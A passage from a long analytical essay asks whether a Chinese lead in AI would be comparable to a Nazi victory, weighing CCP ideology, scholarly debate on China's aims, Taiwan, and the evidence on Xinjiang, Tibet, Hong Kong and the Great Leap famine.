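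Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the CCP woke up to AGI, so in 2024 he was predicting a race that he did not think China had joined. His prediction may yet come true, because China's intentions in 2028 may differ from those reported in 2026. But until China joins the race, this part of the argument resembles the American fear of a German bomb after 1942, except that Germany had already decided against a major effort to build one, while China may still be deciding whether to pursue AGI.

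What China decides may depend partly on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this with a simple game in which two states each choose whether to race. As supporters of racing see it, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state is then better off racing, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if the other does.

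Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of the numbers. They lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because it raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI, and they lower the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage is doubtful. A state now gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does slightly better by racing if its rival races. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and they don't account for the possibility that a mutual race ends in human extinction, which might be worse than losing. With these payoffs, a government's best choice depends on what it believes about the other side, so a mistaken belief that China is racing could lead the United States to race and give China a reason to follow.

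Anthropic's version of the argument doesn't depend on China racing for superintelligence. Anthropic fears that the CCP could stay a few months behind and still put AI to work faster than democracies do, in its army, its security services and the products it sells abroad. That fear fits China's published plans much better than Aschenbrenner's does, but a stronger and more repressive China would fall far short of world conquest.

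## The rival's ideology and its aims toward other peoples

Whether to fear that a Chinese lead in AI would end in Chinese rule over other countries depends on what the CCP wants from them. Years before the war, Hitler published his aim of taking the land to Germany's east, whose inhabitants he saw as an obstacle. The CCP's leaders describe a different goal, a rich and unified China that the party governs permanently and foreigners cannot bully. Scholars have argued for years about whether to believe them and what else they might want.

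### What the party says it wants

CCP doctrine combines Leninism with nationalism. The party takes from Lenin the belief that one disciplined organization, guided by Marxist theory, must control the state, the army and the press. Its nationalism is a story of humiliation and recovery. Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, gives the standard version in *Speech at a Ceremony Marking the Centenary of the Communist Party* (2021). In his account, foreign powers reduced China to a "semi-colonial" society after the Opium War of 1840, and one movement after another failed to save it before the party succeeded. Xi calls the "great rejuvenation of the Chinese nation" the single theme of the party's hundred years. He also says there could have been no rejuvenation without the party, which would mean that anyone who challenges the party is also holding back the nation.

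Foreigners appear in the speech mostly as past oppressors or future partners. Xi says that China has never bullied or subjugated the people of another country and never will, and that any foreigners who try to subjugate China will break their heads on a "great wall of steel". (The official translation has them on a collision course with it.) The claim about the past is false. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and in the 1750s the Qing dynasty, from which the People's Republic inherited most of its borders, all but exterminated the Dzungars, a Mongol people in what is now Xinjiang. Even so, Xi presents conquest to Chinese people as something other nations do, whereas Hitler told Germans it was their right.

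Anniversary speeches are partly for show, so a text the party did not mean to publish is more useful. In April 2013 its General Office sent officials a communiqué now known as Document No. 9. A Chinese-language magazine in the United States obtained it, and ChinaFile published an English translation, *Document 9* (2013). *Document 9* warns against seven trends: constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society, free-market economics, an independent press, critical histories of the party, and doubts about whether China is still socialist. It blames "Western anti-China forces" and Chinese dissidents for spreading these ideas and tells officials to give the ideas no outlet.

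Document No. 9 is about who rules China. It warns against independent courts, an army that answers to the state instead of the party, and "color revolutions", meaning popular uprisings like those in Georgia and Ukraine. It does not discuss ruling anyone abroad. That omission is only modest evidence of the party's aims, because nobody would expect a circular about propaganda to contain a war plan. Still, the CCP's officials were writing for insiders about newspapers and lecture halls, while Backe and Himmler, also writing for insiders, discussed which foreigners would starve or lose their homes.

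The party's main slogan for foreign audiences is a "human community with a shared future". Xi explains it in terms of peaceful development, the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of building infrastructure abroad), and a list of "shared human values" that includes democracy and freedom. Yet the party privately treats "universal values" as a trick to weaken it. The two positions are consistent only if each government decides for itself what democracy and freedom mean. On that reading, the slogan means respecting every government, however it treats its citizens, which would rule out criticising dictators as well as invading small countries.

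China's official statements on AI have a similar emphasis. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China said every country had an equal right to develop AI, whatever its size or political system. China also opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs and wanted humans to keep control of the technology. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. At home, regulators require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values".

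None of these statements threatens other peoples, but they are what one would expect from a country that is behind in AI. A government that cannot buy the best chips has good reason to insist on equal access, and it might lose interest in equality once it had the lead.

### Race, class and assimilation

The Nazis classified people by descent. Marxists classify them by class and Leninists by loyalty, both of which a person can in principle change. But under Mao Zedong, officials labelled families as landlords or rich peasants, and children inherited the label from parents who had long since lost their land. An ideology without a theory of race can therefore still punish people for their ancestry, although the party applied these labels only to its own citizens. It mostly dropped them in 1979.

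The party's nationalism also has an ethnic side. Officially, the Chinese nation consists of 56 ethnic groups, with the Han making up more than 90 percent of the population. The early People's Republic copied the Soviet practice of recognizing minorities separately and giving them nominal autonomy. Around 2011, the scholars Hu Angang and Hu Lianhe argued that the state should blend these groups into one people, partly because they thought the Soviet practice had helped break up the Soviet Union. Under Xi, policy has moved far in that direction, with severe results for Uyghurs and Tibetans.

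Assimilation differs sharply from Nazi racial doctrine, which treated Jews as permanently alien. A government that wants a minority to become like the majority does not need to kill its members and may even encourage intermarriage, but it may still destroy the minority as a people. Walzer's later account of replacing a community by forcibly changing its way of life could cover such a case. The CCP applies assimilation to people it already regards as Chinese, so foreigners' exposure to it depends on whether the party claims their country.

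Xi's language about the nation sometimes sounds biological. In the Chinese text of the centenary speech, he says the nation has no gene for invading others "in its blood". He also asks all the nation's sons and daughters, at home and abroad, to unite behind its rejuvenation, which blurs the difference between Chinese citizens and foreign citizens of Chinese descent. Tsang and Cheung (2024) describe his approach as "China-first" and Sinocentric. Leaders who believe their nation is peaceful by nature may find it hard to notice their own aggression. However, many governments appeal to their diasporas and think well of their own civilizations, and Xi does not rank foreign peoples beneath the Chinese or say they should serve them.

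None of these texts calls for the destruction or servitude of a foreign people. For the nature criterion, this is the most important difference from Nazism. But Chinese power could still be harmful, as imperial Japan was without such a plan.

### Counting what Chinese leaders say

*What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) concludes from official language that China is a "status quo power" whose aims are clear, long-standing and limited. The paper draws on about 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches. Its main sources are the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and *Qiushi*, its policy magazine, along with speeches by Xi and other senior officials. Kang, Wong and Chan searched these for the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

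The second phrase often appears in American warnings about China, but Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What China Doesn't Want*, found it in only 32 articles in the *People's Daily*. They say that leaders use it to describe a trend and to call for better government at home, and that Xi often follows it with an assurance that China does not intend to replace the United States. In 176 of his speeches that mentioned the United States, the dominant theme was cooperation. They also read 290 speeches by Xi and his foreign ministers closely, in Chinese and English, and found no wish to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

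Kang and his co-authors also cite China's conduct. The Qing dynasty at its height ruled about 13 million square kilometres, compared with about 9.4 million today, and Beijing does not claim the lost territory from Mongolia, Russia or Central Asia. It gave North Korea more than 500 square kilometres of disputed land in the 1960s and signed border treaties with Vietnam in 1999 and 2000. A government that wanted living space, as Hitler did, would be unlikely to give up so much land.

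Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist, reached a related conclusion earlier by asking what the party needs to stay in power. *What Does China Want?* (Kuo, 2025) reports that she thinks the party's foreign policy is mostly about its own survival, and that it is not trying to export autocracy. It wants a world in which autocracies like its own can be comfortable. Such a world would be worse for exiles and for people living under other dictators, but it would not require China to govern anybody else, and democracies could go on electing their own leaders.

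An obvious objection to Kang and his co-authors is that governments lie. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, says the team's data show what China *says* it wants. Kang and his co-authors had anticipated this and answered that the party teaches children the same message in primary school, so it must at least be what the party wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones thinks this does not help, because leaders may not themselves believe what they want their people to believe.

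*What Does China Want?*, in the newsletter Pekingnology, which supports the study, offers a better defence. It argues that a government that has taught 1.4 billion people that their country is peaceful suffers politically if it visibly acts otherwise. One of the newsletter's readers was unconvinced, and pointed out that powers on their way to hegemony rarely announce it, and talk instead about protecting trade, resisting another country's empire, or recovering lost land. The reader suspected that official Chinese statements would look much the same whether or not the party had larger ambitions.

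From 1933, Hitler spoke repeatedly in public about his desire for peace. In November 1938 he told a private meeting of German journalists that circumstances had long forced him to talk of almost nothing else, and that it was now time to prepare the public for force. A researcher would have learned very little about his aims by counting the themes of his speeches as chancellor, and much more by reading *Mein Kampf*. The absence of any comparable book by Xi is therefore more reassuring than how often he mentions cooperation.

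The choice of search terms also matters. In a letter in *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall object that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. In his centenary speech, for example, Xi condemns "hegemonic powers" and people who think they have the right to lecture China, but never names the United States.

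Kang and colleagues also describe that speech inaccurately when they write that Xi mentioned foreign policy only to restate China's opposition to aggression overseas. He spent several paragraphs on it, promoting a "new type of international relations" and the Belt and Road Initiative. He also promised "world-class" armed forces and said that China had created "a new model for human advancement". They are right that he did not call for Chinese hegemony.

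Other official texts are harder to reconcile with their account. At the 2017 party congress, Xi set the goal of making China a global leader in national strength and international influence by mid-century. In a speech to senior officials in January 2013, which *Qiushi* published six years later, he said that capitalism would eventually die out and that the party should prepare for a future in which socialism is dominant. Kang and his co-authors are wrong to say that the party has so little to say about leadership. These are large ambitions, but a country can lead the world in strength and influence without ruling it.

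### The case for a plan to displace American power

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, argues in *The Long Game* (2021) that China has been trying for decades to displace the United States as world leader. He relies on party documents, officials' memoirs and leaders' speeches, then checks whether China's military, economic and diplomatic behaviour changed when the texts suggest its strategy did. This method is stronger than counting phrases, because a leader who wanted to hide his aims would have to disguise actions such as shipbuilding as well as his words.

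According to a review in Lawfare, Doshi traces the strategy to three shocks: the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the 1991 Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. These shocks convinced Beijing that the United States was its main threat. It responded by "blunting" American power, for example by buying weapons that could keep the US military out of the western Pacific. Doshi thinks China began building its own regional order after the 2008 financial crisis and turned to global ambitions around 2016.

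In Doshi's account the strategy began with fear, so his account is closer to Weiss's than their conclusions suggest. A party that sees American power as a danger to its rule might try to push that power away from China's coast, and then farther still. Doshi's evidence that China wants to weaken the American position seems good to me. But a country can displace the leading power without ending its independence, as the United States did with Britain in the last century.

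Hal Brands and Michael Beckley give a more alarming version in *Danger Zone* (2022). They write that the CCP is trying to rewrite the rules of order in Asia and far beyond, and that the Philippines would make a tempting target after Taiwan. They argue, largely from history, that rising powers become most dangerous when their growth slows and rivals close in around them, as happened to imperial Germany and Japan, and they think China's ageing population and weakening economy put it in this position in the 2020s. *China's Creative Challenge*, an earlier essay by Brands (2021), also pointed to a meeting in Alaska that year, at which Chinese officials answered brief American complaints with a long attack on the United States.

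Such historical comparisons depend heavily on which cases an author chooses. They also make China resemble enemies that Walzer ranked below Nazi Germany. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *What Does China Want?* likewise compares China with the Kaiser's Germany, another fast-growing state that challenged the leading power of its day. A war with such a country could be catastrophic, as the First World War was, even if the country were not an ultimate threat.

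Matt Pottinger, who served in the first Trump White House, and Mike Gallagher, who chaired a congressional committee on the CCP, regard the party as worse than a challenger. In *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply*, they say it is underwriting proxy wars in several regions to undermine American credibility. If so, the party is willing to let foreigners die for its own advantage, as the superpowers were throughout the Cold War. That is ruthless, but it falls well short of wanting to destroy or enslave a people.

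The scholars who fear China most therefore think it wants primacy, control of Asia's rules and perhaps some of its neighbours' territory. Those aims would support part of the fourth step in the argument about AI, that China would use its power over other states. They would not establish the fifth step, that the result would be as grave as a Nazi victory.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the strongest evidence against the view that China's aims are harmless. Its 23 million people have their own elected government, army and courts, and the CCP intends to end their self-rule. In a passage reprinted by Pekingnology, Kang and his co-authors deny that China poses an existential threat to countries "that it does not already claim sovereignty over". Denny Roy of the East-West Center replies in Asia Times that this is not reassuring, because it implies that China may well be an existential threat to the places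 it does claim.

China's claim to Taiwan is old. The Qing governed the island from 1683 and ceded it to Japan in 1895, over the protests of their negotiator, Li Hongzhang. In 1943 the Allies agreed that it should return to China. The Nationalist government fled there after losing the civil war on the mainland in 1949, and for decades both governments claimed to be the rightful rulers of all China. Kang and colleagues conclude that Chinese leaders would want Taiwan even if it had no factories or military value.

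The party's position on Taiwan has changed over time. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Korea, and likewise Taiwan, win independence from Japan. He took a different view after his Nationalist enemies fled to the island. Its residents' sense of identity has also changed. In surveys, about three in five now identify solely as Taiwanese, and only a few percent solely as Chinese.

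For Walzer, a political community's moral standing comes from its people's common life, not from diplomatic recognition. Taiwan is a political community in this sense, whatever its legal status. China can point out that most governments recognize Beijing and have no formal relations with Taipei, and that most people in Taiwan have Chinese ancestors, but neither fact shows that people in Taiwan have agreed to live under the CCP.

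In November 2026, Xi called unification with Taiwan an "unwavering historical mission" and did not mention force (*China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped*, 2026). Business Standard's *'Reunification is certain'* (2026) quotes his promise to give "full consideration to Taiwan's realities". But China has never renounced force, and its aircraft and ships operate around the island every day. Mint's *China's Xi Jinping vows 'unstoppable' reunification with Taiwan* reports that in December 2025 Chinese forces used at least 89 warplanes in exercises that simulated a blockade of Taiwan's main ports.

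Beijing offers Taiwan "one country, two systems", the formula under which it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy. No major Taiwanese party accepts it, and Taipei says it would ultimately mean submitting to the Chinese Communist Party's authoritarian rule. In its 1993 and 2000 policy papers on Taiwan, China promised not to station troops or officials on the island, but it dropped that promise from the 2022 paper. The same year, China's ambassador to France, Lu Shaye, said on French television that the Taiwanese would need re-education after unification.

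On Walzer's scale of what defeat can bring, unification by force would mean at least the surrender of independence and a political reconstruction the Taiwanese did not choose. That is far worse than losing a province but far less severe than the exile or murder of millions, which no Chinese leader has proposed. If Lu's remark became policy, and the party used schools, prisons and censorship to remake the Taiwanese, their community might end even though nearly all of them survived the conquest. Walzer's later definition might then apply, but Primoratz's standard would not unless China also drove them from the island.

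Taiwan could therefore have a serious claim to face an ultimate threat, but only on a reading of Walzer that counts coerced change without extermination as such a threat. The great many deaths a war would cause do not determine what kind of enemy China is, because ordinary wars also kill a great many people.

China's aims toward Taiwan are evidence of danger to other countries only if Taiwan is its first target rather than its only one. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, has written that after subjugating Taiwan, China could turn to the Philippines or Vietnam. *China's ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (Kang et al., Pearls and Irritations, 2026) counters that Taiwan is not "the first in a list of targets of Chinese conquest." Hitler made a similar claim about his own aims in September 1938, when he demanded the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia,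 and called it his last territorial claim in Europe, but six months later his army was in Prague.

The occupation of Prague, a Czech city, proved that Hitler wanted more than to unite the Germans. A Chinese claim to Mongolia, or to the land that the Qing lost to Russia in the nineteenth century, would be similar evidence. So would an attempt to govern the main islands of the Philippines, which would go beyond China's long dispute over the nearby reefs and waters. Beijing has done none of these things, and it has signed treaties that are evidence against such aims.

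### Whether aims grow with power

A state's present aims may be a poor guide to what it would do if it suddenly had far more power. Realists such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer argue that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so each gathers as much power as it can and tries to dominate its region. As a state grows stronger, it can pursue larger aims. A decisive strategic advantage would be an extreme case, because most of what now deters China from attacking its neighbours would disappear.

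Kang and his co-authors say that the record contradicts this. China's economy grew from about $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, while its territorial claims stayed the same or shrank as it settled disputes. Roy answers that the old claims were already vast, because China had been an empire before it was poor. He adds that China has made small new claims, notably in Bhutan, and now enforces the inherited ones much harder, building bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea and putting more military pressure on Taiwan. Doshi and colleagues also observe that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have not changed.

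Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, now accepts much of this. She still thinks China's goals are constant, but says its tools are expanding and measures it considers defensive look aggressive to everyone else. When American pressure pushed a Hong Kong company out of ports on the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of the shipping companies that had temporarily taken over the ports. A weaker China could have had the same goal but been unable to act on it. Roy expects this kind of pressure to end in "Finlandization" for most of the region, in which a neighbour keeps its government but China can veto its policies.

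Mao's foreign policy is a problem both for Chan's view that China's aims have been constant since 1949 and for the view that they have simply grown with its power. In the 1960s China was desperately poor, yet it supported communist insurgents across Southeast Asia and called for world revolution. Deng Xiaoping, who led the country from the late 1970s, wound most of this down as China grew richer. China's aims changed a great deal when its leadership changed, which is little comfort now that Xi has abolished the limit on his own terms as president, as he did in 2018.

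RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) treats China's goals as still developing and warns against categorical claims about what they will become. In *We want to know what China wants*, published in Pearls and Irritations, Minran Liu, who teaches international relations in Australia, complains that people answer questions about China's intentions with facts about its missiles and political system. If Chinese strength and Chinese fear of containment are both taken as proof of ambition, no evidence could count against the charge.

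A defender of the argument about AI could agree with all of this and reply that nobody knows what the CCP would want if no one could stop it, and that by the time anyone found out it would be too late. But this uncertainty applies to every other government too. The same reasoning would make an American lead just as frightening to China, and it would make a lead held by some future government that nobody has yet imagined even more frightening.

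Democratic institutions protect citizens much better than they protect foreigners, which weakens the usual argument that democracies are safer because voters, courts and journalists restrain their leaders. Roy applies the same reasoning to China when he lists features of its system that might produce a war, including the concentration of power in very few hands and society's inability to remove its leaders. This is a fair reason to worry more about the CCP than about an elected government. But Britain and France ran empires while holding elections. The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and then fought the Filipinos who wanted independence, in a war in which some 200,000 civilians died, mostly from disease and hunger.

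If the worry is that nobody could safely hold a decisive advantage, that is a reason to keep every government from getting one, but no particular reason to compare the CCP with the Nazis.

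## The rival's conduct at home and abroad

Both sides of the debate also look at how the CCP has used the power it already has. People who fear a Chinese lead in AI mostly cite Xinjiang, the far western region where most Uyghurs live. In the Washington Examiner's *China must not be allowed to win the AI arms race*, the analyst Sean Durns writes that AI would let China take what it learned from subjugating Uyghurs and Tibetans and apply it elsewhere, "even into American homes." Anthropic makes a more limited claim, that facial recognition, biometric data and monitored communications made repression in Xinjiang possible on a scale that humans alone could not have achieved.

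### Xinjiang

Xinjiang has nearly 26 million people. About 45 percent are Uyghur and 42 percent are Han Chinese, up from less than 7 percent Han in 1949. Ethnic riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, killed about 200 people in 2009, and in 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 at a railway station in Kunming, far outside the region. In May 2014, Beijing began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism and religious extremism. From 2017, the authorities sent very large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims to what they called vocational training centres. The centres had armed guards, and the trainees could not leave.

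China has never published the number of detainees. When a UN committee asked for it, the government replied that people were "continuously coming and going". Outsiders have had to estimate it from construction tenders, satellite photographs of walls and watchtowers, and leaked local records. According to the UN human rights office (OHCHR 2022), records from particular counties and townships suggest that 10 to 20 percent of non-Han adults there were in some form of detention in 2017 and 2018. One set of police spreadsheets lists about 286,000 people, almost everyone in Konasheher county, and shows more than 12 percent of the county's non-Han adults in detention.

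The same share of all Uyghur adults would be about a million people. But Konasheher is in the heavily Uyghur south, where the campaign was harshest, so a regional total based on it could be too high. OHCHR would not confirm any total, but it concluded that between 2017 and 2019 the centres held "a substantial proportion" of the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities.

Police used a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to help choose whom to detain. It combined information from many sources and flagged people for things like downloading religious material or talking to someone abroad. Police then followed up and might send the person to a camp. A leaked list from Karakax county gives the reasons for holding 311 people, including having too many children, wearing a veil or beard, and applying for a passport without then leaving the country. Some former detainees told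 OHCHR that officials had simply said they had a quota to fill.

The system still needed many people. The Uyghur Tribunal's *Judgment* (2021), by an unofficial panel in London, concludes that the campaign required thousands of staff, and more likely hundreds of thousands. According to OHCHR, the government also sent over a million officials to stay in mainly rural homes, where they watched what families said and whether they prayed. Stalin's camps and labour colonies held about two and a half million prisoners at their peak, and his police kept track of them on paper. Anthropic is right that the technology let police find people whose only offence was something they had done in private, but the internment itself was labour-intensive, and earlier dictatorships had interned people on a large scale without AI.

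Witnesses told the Uyghur Tribunal that guards packed as many as 50 people into 22-square-metre cells, locked them into metal "tiger chairs" for hours or days, and raped women and men. UN investigators interviewed 26 former detainees, and two-thirds described treatment that would amount to torture or other ill-treatment, according to the South China Morning Post's *China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang, UN says*.

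China says it closed the centres in 2019. By then its courts were sending far more people to prison. The number of people in Xinjiang sentenced to more than five years rose from 8,136 in 2016 to 86,655 in 2017.

Birth rates fell just as abruptly, from 15.88 per thousand people in Xinjiang in 2017 to 8.14 in 2019. In Hotan, a prefecture that is 96 percent Uyghur, the rate fell from 20.94 to 8.58 between 2016 and 2018. The government attributes the decline to urbanization and a 2017 rule change that ended minorities' right to have one more child than the Han. A low birth rate alone is not evidence of coercion, and China's national rate had fallen to about 6.4 by 2023. But Xinjiang's rate nearly halved in two years, and doctors there performed 243 sterilizations per 100,000 inhabitants in 2018, against 32 nationally. County rules also prescribed "vocational skills education and training" for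 people who had too many children. Several women told OHCHR that officials had forced them to have abortions or accept contraceptive devices.

The evidence on forced labour is harder to interpret because the programmes also have an ordinary economic purpose. Southern Xinjiang is poor, and the government says it moved an average of 2.76 million "surplus" rural workers a year into other jobs between 2014 and 2019. Some of them probably wanted to go, but workers cannot easily turn down a job when they know that their neighbours are in a camp. One county's official plan deducted points from people with "old-fashioned and stubborn ideas" who were reluctant to attend training, and experts at the International Labour Organization found signs that officials threatened to intern people who refused.

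The Uyghur Tribunal also examined the treatment of Uyghur culture. It found that the number of children in boarding schools rose by 43.5 percent between 2017 and 2019, to 880,400, under a policy that Xinjiang's education department designed to isolate them from their families' influence. It estimated that about 16,000 mosques, or 65 percent of the region's total, had been damaged or destroyed.

### What the legal findings mean

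On January 19, 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared that China was committing genocide and crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. His successor, Antony Blinken, agreed. Neither published the evidence or explained the legal reasoning. *Foreign Policy* reported in February that the State Department's lawyers had thought there was enough evidence for crimes against humanity but not for genocide. The Uyghur Tribunal asked the US government for its reasons, did not get them, and gave the declaration no weight.

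Geoffrey Nice, a British barrister who had worked at the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, led the tribunal's panel of nine unpaid members, only a few of them lawyers. The panel required proof beyond reasonable doubt. In December 2021 it found China responsible for torture and for crimes against humanity that included imprisonment, rape, enforced sterilization and forcible transfer. It did not find murder or extermination proved. People had died in custody from torture and neglect, but the panel could not establish that anyone intended the deaths, and it found "no evidence of organised mass killings."

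The panel also decided that enslavement was not proved, because nobody had bought, sold or otherwise owned the workers. Walzer uses "enslavement" more loosely. He was thinking partly of the Poles who wore a letter P on German farms, and most of them did not belong to their employers either. A reader can accept the panel's verdict and still ask whether Uyghur forced labour comes near Walzer's threshold.

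The panel found that China had committed genocide, but on a narrow ground. The Genocide Convention lists five acts, only one of which is killing. Any of them counts as genocide if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part, and courts have taken "destroy" to mean physical or biological destruction. The panel based its verdict on only one of the acts, measures to prevent births. The researcher Adrian Zenz had estimated that by 2040 there would be between 2.6 and 4.6 million fewer Uyghurs than without the policy. The panel treated these people who would never be born as the part of the group that China intended to destroy.

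This is a bold reading of the Convention, and an official court might well reject it. The panel said that it would have preferred not to reach such a verdict, and that no court had ever decided a genocide case solely on acts that killed nobody. Its independence is also open to question, because the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organization, had asked for the tribunal and supplied its first funding. China ignored invitations to take part. The BBC's *China committed genocide against Uyghurs, independent tribunal rules* notes that the ruling has no legal force and that Beijing called the panel a "pseudo tribunal". But the panel rejected the charges of murder, extermination and enslavement, which suggests that it was not determined to convict.

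OHCHR published its assessment on August 31, 2022, after interviewing 40 people and studying official statistics, satellite images and leaked files, including the China Cables. ICIJ's *UN reports China may have committed crimes against humanity in Xinjiang camps* explains that the Cables contained an operations manual for the camps. OHCHR based its findings on what it could reasonably conclude, which is a lower standard than a criminal court's. It cautiously concluded that the arbitrary and discriminatory detention "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity," and it made no finding on genocide.

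China's 131-page response accused the UN of ignoring the damage done by terrorism, according to ASIS International's *UN Investigation Finds Human Rights Violations*. That October, the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the UN's report.

The findings disagree mostly over the meaning of "genocide". The Conversation's *How an independent tribunal came to rule that China is guilty* points out that scholars of genocide tend to define it as the planned destruction of a group's social life, which need not involve killing its members. The case against China is strong under that definition but fails under the ordinary meaning, which most people take from the Holocaust. Since the word now covers such different acts, a comparison with Nazi Germany has to rest on the underlying facts.

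By 2025 the most visible controls in Xinjiang had eased. Many checkpoints were gone, and officials counted some 300 million tourist visits in 2024. But people who received long sentences in 2017 are still in prison, and independent investigators still cannot work freely in the region. In 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws behind the campaign remained in force. In September 2025 China's legislature took up a draft law on "ethnic unity" that called for teaching Mandarin to preschool children. The party seems to have replaced an emergency campaign with a permanent, less violent policy of assimilation that has much the same goal.

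### Xinjiang and Germany before the war

Marie van der Zyl compared Xinjiang with Nazi Germany, citing people being forced onto trains, religious men having their beards trimmed, women being sterilized, and concentration camps. The Uyghur Tribunal called such comparisons well-intentioned but unhelpful. Xinjiang had no organized mass killing. Its camps released people, sometimes after three to six months, whereas the tribunal said the Nazis never intended to release Jews. Officials also encouraged Han men to marry Uyghur women, a policy the Nazis would not have considered for Germans and Jews.

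The panel is wrong about the releases. The Nazis sent about 30,000 Jewish men to camps in November 1938, and most were home within months, usually on condition that they left Germany. The contrast holds for the wartime camps, but Churchill and his colleagues had to judge the Germany of 1939 and 1940. Xinjiang looks worse than that Germany in one respect, the number of people interned. The German concentration camps held about 21,000 people in August 1939, while China interned many times that number, out of a minority not much larger than the Jewish population of Europe.

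The likeness to Nazi Germany is real in some ways. The Chinese state targeted the Uyghurs as a people. It treated ordinary signs of being Uyghur and Muslim as symptoms of a disease, locked up a large share of the adults, and set out to reduce the number of children. One official speech from the campaign called on cadres to "break their lineage, break their roots". The sociologist Ton Zwaan reminded the panel that genocidal intentions develop over time, and that it took more than seven years and the outbreak of a world war before the Nazis decided to kill the Jews.

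Zwaan's point is a reason not to be complacent, but it is not enough to justify the comparison. The mass internments in Xinjiang began nine years ago, and the party has not moved towards mass killing since, although it has complete control of the region and nobody has been able to stop it. Its purposes also differ from the Nazis'. Before the war the Nazis wanted the Jews gone and pressed them to emigrate, while Chinese officials confiscated Uyghurs' passports to keep them in the country. The party wants to assimilate the Uyghurs, which may meet Walzer's later definition but not Primoratz's standard. The forcible transfers that the panel found are a step towards driving a people from its homeland, but most Uyghurs still live in Xinjiang.

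Durns moves from Xinjiang to American homes in one sentence and doesn't explain why Beijing would want to treat Americans the way it treats a minority it suspects of separatism.

### Tibet, Hong Kong and the exiles

Tibet comes closest to a foreign country that the CCP conquered and kept. It had governed itself since the fall of the Qing, with its own army and currency, although no major power recognized its independence. Chinese troops defeated its small army in October 1950, and the following year Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed an agreement that accepted Chinese rule in return for autonomy. The army crushed a revolt in Lhasa in 1959, and the Dalai Lama fled to India. By the time Mao died in 1976, the authorities and their Red Guards had closed or wrecked nearly all of Tibet's thousands of monasteries.

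The Tibetan government in exile says 1.2 million Tibetans died as a result. The British writer Patrick French, who once campaigned for Tibet, examined the records behind that figure and found them unusable. He thought as many as half a million deaths was more likely. His estimate is also rough, and it includes deaths from hunger. China's 1953 census counted fewer than three million Tibetans, so if he is right, about one in six died. Proportionally, that is a much heavier loss of life than anything known from Xinjiang. It is odd that people who compare the CCP with the Nazis pay less attention to Tibet.

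Policy in Tibet resembles policy in Xinjiang, but with less internment. UN experts said in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children were in state boarding schools that teach mainly in Mandarin. The Dalai Lama, who turned 90 in 2025, says his office will find his successor, but Beijing insists that it must approve the choice.

In Hong Kong, by contrast, people lost their freedoms but mostly kept their lives and property, which is political reconstruction on Walzer's list of what defeat can bring. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 and rewrote the election rules so that only approved "patriots" could stand. In November 2024 a court jailed 45 opposition figures for organizing an unofficial primary election. In December 2025 the largest pro-democracy party voted to dissolve itself, and a court convicted the newspaper publisher Jimmy Lai of colluding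 with foreign forces.

The party also pursues its critics abroad. Two-thirds of the people OHCHR interviewed about Xinjiang said they had suffered intimidation or reprisals, often through threatening calls or pressure on relatives at home. In 2015 the bookseller Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen, vanished from his flat in Thailand and reappeared in Chinese custody. Hong Kong's police offer rewards for the capture of activists in Britain, North America and Australia. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years.

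The Nazis also hunted exiles. In 1935 their agents kidnapped the journalist Berthold Jacob from Switzerland. But persecuting exiles is common among dictatorships. Stalin did it, and the governments of Iran and Russia have done it in recent years. The targets are nearly always people the regime regards as its own subjects.

### The famine and the party that caused it

The CCP's largest death toll came from a famine. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward, a drive to industrialize rapidly in which officials merged family farms into huge communes. Local leaders competed to report impossibly large harvests. The state based its share on those reports and took so much of the real grain that villagers starved. China exported more than four million tonnes of grain in 1959.

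Scholars' estimates of excess deaths in China between 1958 and 1962, meaning deaths beyond those expected in normal years, range from about 17 million to 45 million or more. The demographers Ansley Coale and Judith Banister estimated 27 million and 30 million respectively, the Chinese historian Cao Shuji 32.5 million, and the journalist Yang Jisheng 36 million. Frank Dikötter, who worked in provincial party archives, estimates at least 45 million. A few writers in China defend totals below four million, which specialists do not take seriously. Each estimate depends heavily on what death rate its author considers normal and how many deaths they think officials never registered.

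The middle of that range is about the number of people the Hunger Plan would have starved. Backe intended to get grain for Germany by starving people, whereas Mao wanted steel and quick communism and did not set out to kill peasants to get them.

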